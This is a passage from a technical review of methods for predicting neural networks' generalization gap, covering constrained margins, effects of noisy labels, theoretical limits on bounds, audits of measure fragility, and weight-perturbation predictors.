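| 2: SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 51.12 | 32.05 | 38.08 | 34.72 |
| 4: CINIC-10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 21.48 | 31.79 | 33.76 | 52.80 |
| 5: CINIC-10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 5.12 | 15.92 | 20.33 | 53.56 |
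| 6: Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 30.52 | 43.99 | 40.06 | – |
| 7: Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 12.60 | 12.59 | 13.19 | – |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 13.54 | 9.24 | 10.30 | 30.25 |
| 9: CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 51.46 | 25.86 | 33.16 | 33.51 |
| **Mean, Tasks 1–5** | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 29.3 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 50.9 |
| **Mean, Tasks 6–9** | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 24.2 | – |

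Restricting the search raised the average τ over all eight tasks from 0.24 to 0.66, so the share of network pairs ordered correctly rose from about 62% to 83%. The predictor's average CMI score also barely fell between the development and final tasks, while the score for margins on blended images fell from 31.6 to 13.9. The predictor did particularly well on Task 9, whose networks had trained on flipped and cropped images. It uses no augmentation, so it doesn't test networks on changes they have already fitted.

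Constrained margins' average lead over the competition winner depends on Task 9, which has only 32 networks and accounts for almost half of their total score on the final tasks. Without that task, their mean score is 18.9, compared with 21.9 for the winner and 21.2 for the combination of Gi-score and mixup error.

Generated images scored higher than constrained margins on four of the six tasks they share, with a large lead on Tasks 4 and 5. On Tasks 8 and 9, their average scores are almost equal, at 31.9 and 32.5. Constrained margins can also rank networks trained on Flowers and Pets, for which the GAN paper reported no scores.

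Two further experiments support the idea that the choice of direction matters. On Task 1, margins along components 1 to 10 predicted test accuracy far better than margins along ten random components. Margins along some later groups of ten components ranked the networks in reverse. As Mouton allowed more components, the predictor got worse until it matched the ordinary input margin.

The boundary points are only somewhat more realistic. In Mouton's pictures, the constrained search blacks out parts of CIFAR-10 photographs or changes their colours. Some Fashion-MNIST garments gain faint sleeves and become pullovers, and one pair of trousers gains a shoe-like shape and becomes an ankle boot. The components are straight lines through the data, so they can only roughly follow the set of real photographs.

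### Where constrained margins fail

Task 5 had by far the lowest score. Its networks are nearly identical to those of Task 4 but lack batch normalization. Allowing more components helped on Task 5 but hurt on the other development tasks. Even the best number, 270, gave a τ of only 0.40 on Task 5. Mouton could not test whether batch normalization affected the results on other tasks, because the organisers had merged it into the networks' weights and no longer remembered which tasks used it.

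The scores on Tasks 7 and 8 are probably low because the networks in these two tasks have the most similar test accuracies, which makes them the hardest to rank.

Margin also ranks networks less accurately when they differ in depth. On Task 1, margin is clearly related to test accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the same margin corresponds to different accuracies in the two groups. The same pattern appears more weakly on several other tasks. The remaining hyperparameters show no consistent pattern. Among networks that differ only in batch size, for instance, τ was 0.92 on Task 1 and 0.00 on Task 7.

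Mouton also describes a case in which the method must fail. Each example has two features. The first is always 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is random noise. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right, and every example is at distance 1 from the classifier's decision boundary.

- If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the data vary most along the first feature, and the constrained margin is 1, as it should be.
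- If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the data vary most along the noise. The boundary runs almost parallel to that direction, so the constrained margin is enormous although the classes are no further apart.

Mouton argues, based on the good scores, that natural photographs rarely look like this. The assumption may be less safe for data where the classes differ only in a small detail, such as a lesion in a medical scan, while everything else varies more.

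### Margins of mislabelled and noisy images

The PGDL scores come from standard research datasets, but real training sets often contain mistakes. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, tested how such mistakes affect ordinary input margins. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the width. For some networks, they gave a random wrong label to 20% of the MNIST images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. For others, they replaced the same share of images with random noise with the original image's average brightness and spread. Almost all the networks still fitted their training sets perfectly. Theunissen et al. then computed the margins of 10,000 training images per network with a precise optimization method, which took almost nine million searches for each dataset.

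Wider networks had larger average margins and higher accuracy, whichever kind of data they trained on. Ordinary input margins can therefore work when networks differ in a single respect. But mislabelled images and noise images both had much smaller margins than the clean images in the same network, and the two kinds of mistake had different effects on everything else:

- Wrong labels also shrank the margins of the clean images, and the networks became less accurate. The smaller average margin correctly signals a larger gap.
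- Noise images hardly changed the margins of the clean images. On MNIST they hardly changed accuracy either, so the smaller average margin is misleading. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did fall noticeably.

Suppose a network trained on clean digits has an average margin of 2. A second network is trained on a set in which 20% of the images are noise. The noise images have an average margin of 1, and the clean images still average 2. The second network's average margin is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it appears to generalize worse even if both networks are equally accurate on new digits.

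A network that fits every label must place a boundary between any two training images with different labels, so an image's margin can't exceed its distance to the nearest differently labelled image. A mislabelled 3 sits among correctly labelled 3s, so the wrong label lowers this limit for the image and its neighbours. However, Mouton found that the limit explained only 17% of the variation in margins in an MNIST network and 11% in a CIFAR-10 network, and actual margins were about ten times smaller than the limit. The small margins of noise images are harder to explain, since on MNIST these images lie far from all others and could have very large margins. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that once the network has memorized such an image, nothing in training pushes the boundary further away.

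Hidden-layer margins were less reliable in this setting. For the MNIST networks, Mouton found that the average hidden margin shrank as the networks became wider and more accurate, so ranking them by this margin would have reversed their order. Most of the shrinkage disappeared without the usual division by the layer's total variation, which suggests this rescaling distorts comparisons between layers of different widths.

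Theunissen and colleagues conclude that average margins are comparable only between networks whose training sets contain similar shares of unusual images. Networks trained on one dataset with different hyperparameters, as in PGDL, meet this condition if they all fit the same examples. Comparing a network trained on a cleaned dataset with one trained on the original violates it, so a difference in their average margins may reflect the removed images. Constrained margins might reduce the problem by ignoring unusual directions, but Mouton and colleagues evaluated them only on the PGDL networks.

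## Audits of generalization predictors, and how far the evidence reaches (2023–2026)

Average margins became misleading when Theunissen and colleagues mixed noise images into the training set. Since 2023, other researchers have looked for the limits of generalization predictors more systematically, through proofs and experiments. Most of their results concern numbers computed from a network's weights, but some of the reasoning also applies to predictors that alter the training images.

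### Why no bound is tight in every setting

A generalization bound is a guarantee of the form

error on new data < training error + *C*

where *C* is a number computed from the trained network and its training set, and the inequality holds with high probability. The bound is tight if the two sides are close. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is tight for every combination of learning algorithm and data distribution. They prove that no such bound exists in the overparameterized setting, where the training set is too small to determine which of the many models that fit it is right.

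VC dimension measures the size of a model family as the largest number *d* of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most *d*/2 examples, any error estimate computed from the model and its training set will be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in a large share of cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 images in two classes, and a network family can produce every possible labelling of them. A network trains on 500 of the images and fits all 500 labels. The true labels of the other 500 could be anything, for example:

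- they all match the network's predictions, so its error over the 1,000 images is 0%
- they have nothing to do with its predictions, so it gets about 250 wrong and its error is 25%

The network and its training labels are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only these gives the same answer for both. An answer of 12.5% is off by 12.5 points in each case, and any other answer is off by more in one of them.

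Gastpar and colleagues point out that the argument works even for half of a standard dataset such as MNIST, as long as one assumes nothing about how labels relate to images. Held-out data avoid the problem by supplying new labels, but the theorem excludes them because measuring the error afterwards gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes.

Knowing the training algorithm doesn't remove the difficulty. An algorithm that does well on some problems must be biased towards them, and it will produce the same model when the training data happen to fit that bias but the true rule does not. Gastpar and colleagues show this for an artificial family of rules with 11 classes, in which any two rules agree on only one input in 11, so the algorithm's error is either 0% or about 91%. Even with a complete description of the algorithm, an estimate lands within 45 points of the true error at most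 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. These rules use modular arithmetic and are very different from classifying photographs, but neural networks can represent the two-class version and sometimes learn it.

A bound can still be tight if it assumes something about the data or the algorithm. An algorithm is loss-stable, roughly, if its loss changes little when the training set changes slightly. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently loss-stable algorithms have tight bounds, and that some biases that make an algorithm unstable rule out tight bounds.

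The 2023 theorem also applies to predictors that alter training images, since they too use only the network and its training set, although neither paper's argument is specific to them. These predictors add an assumption about the data, such as that mirroring an image preserves its label. If that were true and the other 500 images in the example were mirror images of the training images, their true labels would be known, and counting mistakes on flipped training images would measure the error on those 500 exactly. The estimate depends on that assumption and covers only new images that resemble the altered ones.

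The theorem is about numerical estimates, so it is compatible with good PGDL scores, which measure only how well a predictor ranks networks. But ranking also needs assumptions, because if the labels of unseen images could be anything, two networks that both fit the training set would be equally likely to generalize better, and no predictor could beat chance. Success on PGDL must therefore depend on regularities in photographs and in standard training, which may not hold elsewhere.

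### Changing one training setting at a time

In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis ask whether generalization measures stay stable when a change in training hardly affects test error. They keep the data and architecture fixed, change one training setting, and compare the measure before and after. They call a measure fragile if its size or trend changes sharply.

Their main example is the path norm, which had done fairly well in the 2019 comparison of forty measures. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcut connections, on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images with two common optimizers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

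| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about ten-thousandfold |

Test error followed a similar curve in all three cases. The path norms of a network trained with SGD and one trained with Adam at the same learning rate can differ by a factor of up to a million, although the networks are about equally accurate.

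After training accuracy reached 100%, the path norm also kept changing, slowly declining with SGD and continuing to rise with Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that the training loss can still fall at this stage if the network's scores grow, and that Adam amplifies this growth. On a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, networks trained by SGD with more wrong labels had smaller path norms at a learning rate of 0.001 but larger ones at 0.1.

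To compare measures, Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and computed

spread = median of |ln *C*₁ − ln *C*₂|

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the measure's values for the two networks. A spread of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between equally accurate networks. They repeated this for three architectures on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the median over the six combinations.

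| Measure | Spread | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse of the score margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, original version | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

The last measure multiplies together one number from each layer, so small differences compound in deep networks. For the much shallower Network in Network models on CIFAR-10, the factor was about 38.

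The parameter count is stable because no training setting affects it, yet its ranking of the networks in the 2019 study had a slight negative correlation with the correct one. A stable measure can therefore still predict poorly, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. The spread also doesn't account for how much a measure differs between accurate and inaccurate networks. If a measure varied threefold between equally accurate networks but a thousandfold between accurate and inaccurate ones, it could still rank them well.

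They discuss the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which function a network learns. They agree, but argue that the response should match the change in test error.

### A measure that ignores the dataset and a bound that reflects it

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of randomly perturbed copies of a network. The original version in the table is

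(1/√*n*) × √(‖*w*‖²/(4σ²) + ln(*n*/δ) + 10)

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, σ is the scale of the perturbation and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same hyperparameters. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest with more data on MNIST. The PAC-Bayes measure took nearly the same values on all three datasets. For ranking networks trained on one dataset, this failure hardly matters. For estimating a gap in percentage points it is fatal, because the same value corresponds to very different errors.

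A bound from earlier work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis did reflect the difficulty of the data. It ignores the trained weights and uses the probability *P* that a network with random weights already labels the whole training set correctly:

−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/*P*) + ln *n* + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (*n* − 1)

Here δ and γ are allowed chances of failure. With two classes, 10,000 images and both chances set to 1%:

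- if ln(1/*P*) = 1,000, the error is below 9.7%
- if ln(1/*P*) = 5,000, the error is below 39.5%
- if all 2^10,000 possible labellings were equally likely, ln(1/*P*) would be 6,931 and the bound 50.1%, about what guessing gives

The probability *P* is too small to measure directly, so Zhang and Louis approximated it with a Gaussian process, the mathematical limit of very wide networks. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound preserved their order and stayed close to the test error. It also rose smoothly as label corruption increased.

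Because *P* depends only on the architecture and the data, two networks that differ only in batch size or learning rate get the same bound, so the bound can't rank them. It also applies only to a typical network among those that fit the training set, not to the particular one that someone has trained.

Numerically tight bounds can also be misleading. Zhang and Louis examined compression bounds, which are among the tightest available. These bounds add a compressed network's training error to a penalty for its complexity. The penalty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, and the training error made up most of the bound.

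### How perturbed-image predictors would fare

The audit covers weight norms, PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures, compression bounds, score margins and parameter counts. It includes no predictor that alters the input images. The table below is therefore inferred from how three such predictors work and was not tested in the audit.

| Test | Error on within-class blends | Error on flipped and cropped images | Constrained margins |
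|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weights, identical predictions | pass | pass | pass |
| Same pixel shuffle for every image, fully connected network | pass | fail | pass |
| More wrong labels | probably pass | pass only without augmented training | probably pass |
| Different optimizer, same test error | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Harder dataset | unclear | unclear | probably fail |

In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the predictions. Zhang and Louis used this to construct a training schedule with an exponentially growing learning rate, which produces much larger weights than ordinary training but the same predictions at every step. Path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. A generalization predictor that uses only the network's outputs on altered images would give the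 same value under both schedules.

The pixel test applies one fixed shuffle to every MNIST image, in both training and testing. A fully connected network does not rely on which pixels are neighbours, so its test error stayed at about 3%. Blending is unaffected, because the average of two shuffled images is the shuffled version of their average. Constrained margins also stay the same, because the directions used to compute them are shuffled along with the pixels. But flipping a shuffled image moves its pixel values to positions that play a different role in the network's input. The flip test would therefore predict a large generalization gap even though the network is as accurate as before.

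Blending two training images of the same class doesn't always expose wrong labels, although Natekar and Sharma argued that it should in a deep network. In a linear classifier, the scores for an average of two images are the averages of their scores, so if both images score highest for "cat", their blend does too. Any linear classifier that fits its training set therefore has a mixup error of exactly zero. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, such a classifier can fit random labels on up to about 3,000 images, and its accuracy on new images would then be no better than guessing. Blending within a class can reveal memorization only where the network's scores are nonlinear between training images.

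The result of the optimizer test is harder to predict. An error rate can't grow a millionfold as the path norm did, but the spread measures ratios, so small error rates can still produce a large one. Two equally accurate networks that misclassify 0.1% and 0.4% of blends differ by a factor of four, more than the path norm's typical 2.9. Constrained margins have a related weakness when networks differ in depth.

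Margins seem least reliable for comparisons between datasets, because their size depends on the problem, as Yak and colleagues showed with spirals. Published CMI scores don't test this, because they compare networks only within a task.

### Predictors that use changes in the weights

Several recent predictors use changes in the weights instead of changes in the images. One family treats the path the weights follow during training as a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale, and estimates its dimension. A higher dimension means a more convoluted path, which is supposed to indicate a larger generalization gap.

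In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested a fractal dimension measure that had correlated positively with the generalization gap. They found that hyperparameters accounted for part of the correlation and that the measure failed for networks trained from poor starting weights. Their tests included correlations with hyperparameters held fixed, an approach similar to PGDL's CMI score. According to García Redondo's (2024) slides on the study, they tested fully connected networks with five and seven layers, AlexNet and another convolutional network.

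Florindo and Misturini (2024), in *An Empirical Fractal Measure to Predict the Generalization of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the dimension by perturbing the weights locally, which avoids recording the whole training path. Their later paper, *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026), returns to the training path:

1. Record the weights after every pass through the training set.
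2. Compute the logarithm of the ratio between each weight's successive values.
3. Fit a Lévy stable distribution to these changes. Its parameter α is 2 for a normal distribution and smaller when large jumps are more common.
4. Use α, which is also the slope of a line fitted to the distribution's Fourier transform on suitable logarithmic scales, as the predictor.

PGDL entrants could not have used this method, because the organisers supplied only trained networks. The table compares the method's Kendall's τ with those of two of the 27 baselines that Florindo and Misturini list.

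| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier fractal dimension | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.551 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.613 | 0.545 | 0.546 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from the origin | 0.369 | 0.676 | 0.516 |

They describe their measure as the best on all three datasets, but the PAC-Bayes measure in the last row is slightly ahead on SVHN, and the lead on MNIST is only 0.005. They do not report how many networks they ranked, so it's hard to judge whether such small differences mean anything. They also do not repeat Tan and colleagues' check with hyperparameters held fixed. None of the baselines perturbs the training images.

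Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, measures how much a trained network's outputs change when its weights change slightly:

test prediction variance = average of ‖*f*(*x*; *w* + δ*w*) − *f*(*x*; *w*)‖²

where *w* is the trained weights, δ*w* is a small random change to them, and the average runs over images and changes. To a first approximation this equals the trace of *HC*, the sum of the diagonal entries of a product of two matrices. *H* describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and *C* describes the size and direction of the changes.

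In the experiments on predicting test performance, the weight changes come from label noise. Arpit adds random noise to the trained network's own outputs on the training images, continues training on these noisy targets and records how much the predictions change. Ye proposed a similar procedure in 1998, but with training from scratch.

One can estimate the quantity from training images, despite its name. Arpit proves that the estimates from training and test images converge as the network gets wider and the datasets grow, if the weight changes are equally large in all directions. In 324 synthetic settings with 1,000 training examples, the two estimates agreed closely even for networks one unit wide. They disagreed badly with only ten examples, and when the noise was so large that the network began to fit it.

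The agreement holds whether or not the network generalizes well, so it doesn't show that the variance predicts the gap. The evidence for that is a separate observation that, among networks with low training loss, those with smaller variance tended to have lower test loss. When regularization was strong enough to keep a network from fitting its training data, the variance kept falling while the test loss rose. A user therefore has to check first that the training loss is low, which takes no new data.

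Arpit tested this on CIFAR-10, on several pretrained ImageNet networks, and on four networks retrained on Oxford Pets with 10% wrong labels. On Pets, a smaller variance consistently went with higher accuracy among versions of the same network, but the relationship was weaker across architectures. These tests cover larger networks than PGDL's, but they compare the variance with test loss or accuracy, not with the generalization gap. For choosing between trained networks, Arpit compared the variance only with sharpness, in an experiment on robustness to later label noise. The tests again left out perturbed-image predictors, so there is no direct evidence on whether changing weights or changing images works better.

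### Evidence beyond small image classifiers

PGDL's networks are small convolutional classifiers without shortcut connections. A few studies went beyond such networks; for example, Schiff and colleagues' tests on rotated images and the tests of generated images both included ResNets. Most results are still rankings of networks by generalization gap. The main evidence for predicting the gap in percentage points comes from margin regressions and generated images.

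PGDL's networks also fit their training sets almost perfectly, so ranking them by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. This is not true of language models. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) describes a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with different amounts of preceding text available for each prediction. Over much of the range, more text lowered both the training loss and the loss on held-out stories, but the training loss fell faster, so the gap widened. Over that range, even a perfect predictor of the gap would have favored the models with higher held-out loss.

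A limited search found no study that used perturbed training examples to predict the generalization gap of a transformer or language model. The related work that it did find takes other routes:

- *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives bounds on the gap of large language models. It splits the expected test loss into unavoidable randomness in the text, the model's failure to fit its training data, and the generalization gap.
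- Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, gave language models different versions of the same input and measured how much their answers, confidence and internal activations changed. No model was stable on every measure, and the ranking of models could reverse between datasets. They altered evaluation inputs, not training examples, and did not estimate a gap between the two.
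- Arpit also ran experiments on BERT, a transformer for language tasks, but by perturbing weights.

Text would require different perturbations, because averaging two sentences doesn't produce a sentence the way averaging two photographs produces an image. One could instead blend the sentences' representations inside the network, but blending at a hidden layer lowered most of Schiff and colleagues' scores on images.

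The requirement that test data come from the same source as the training data also limits the evidence. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the 2019 comparison of measures to corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 test images. Some kinds of measure that track the ordinary gap only weakly were more informative about the gap on these altered images. A predictor's PGDL score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works after such a shift.

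For regression and tabular data, the tests described so far mostly cover the older refitting methods and, at most, very small neural networks. Among the tests of margins, Yak and colleagues' points on a plane are the closest to tabular data. Accuracy on altered examples has no direct equivalent when the label is a number, because a small change in the prediction is not simply right or wrong. One would have to use squared error and decide how much the true value should change with the input.
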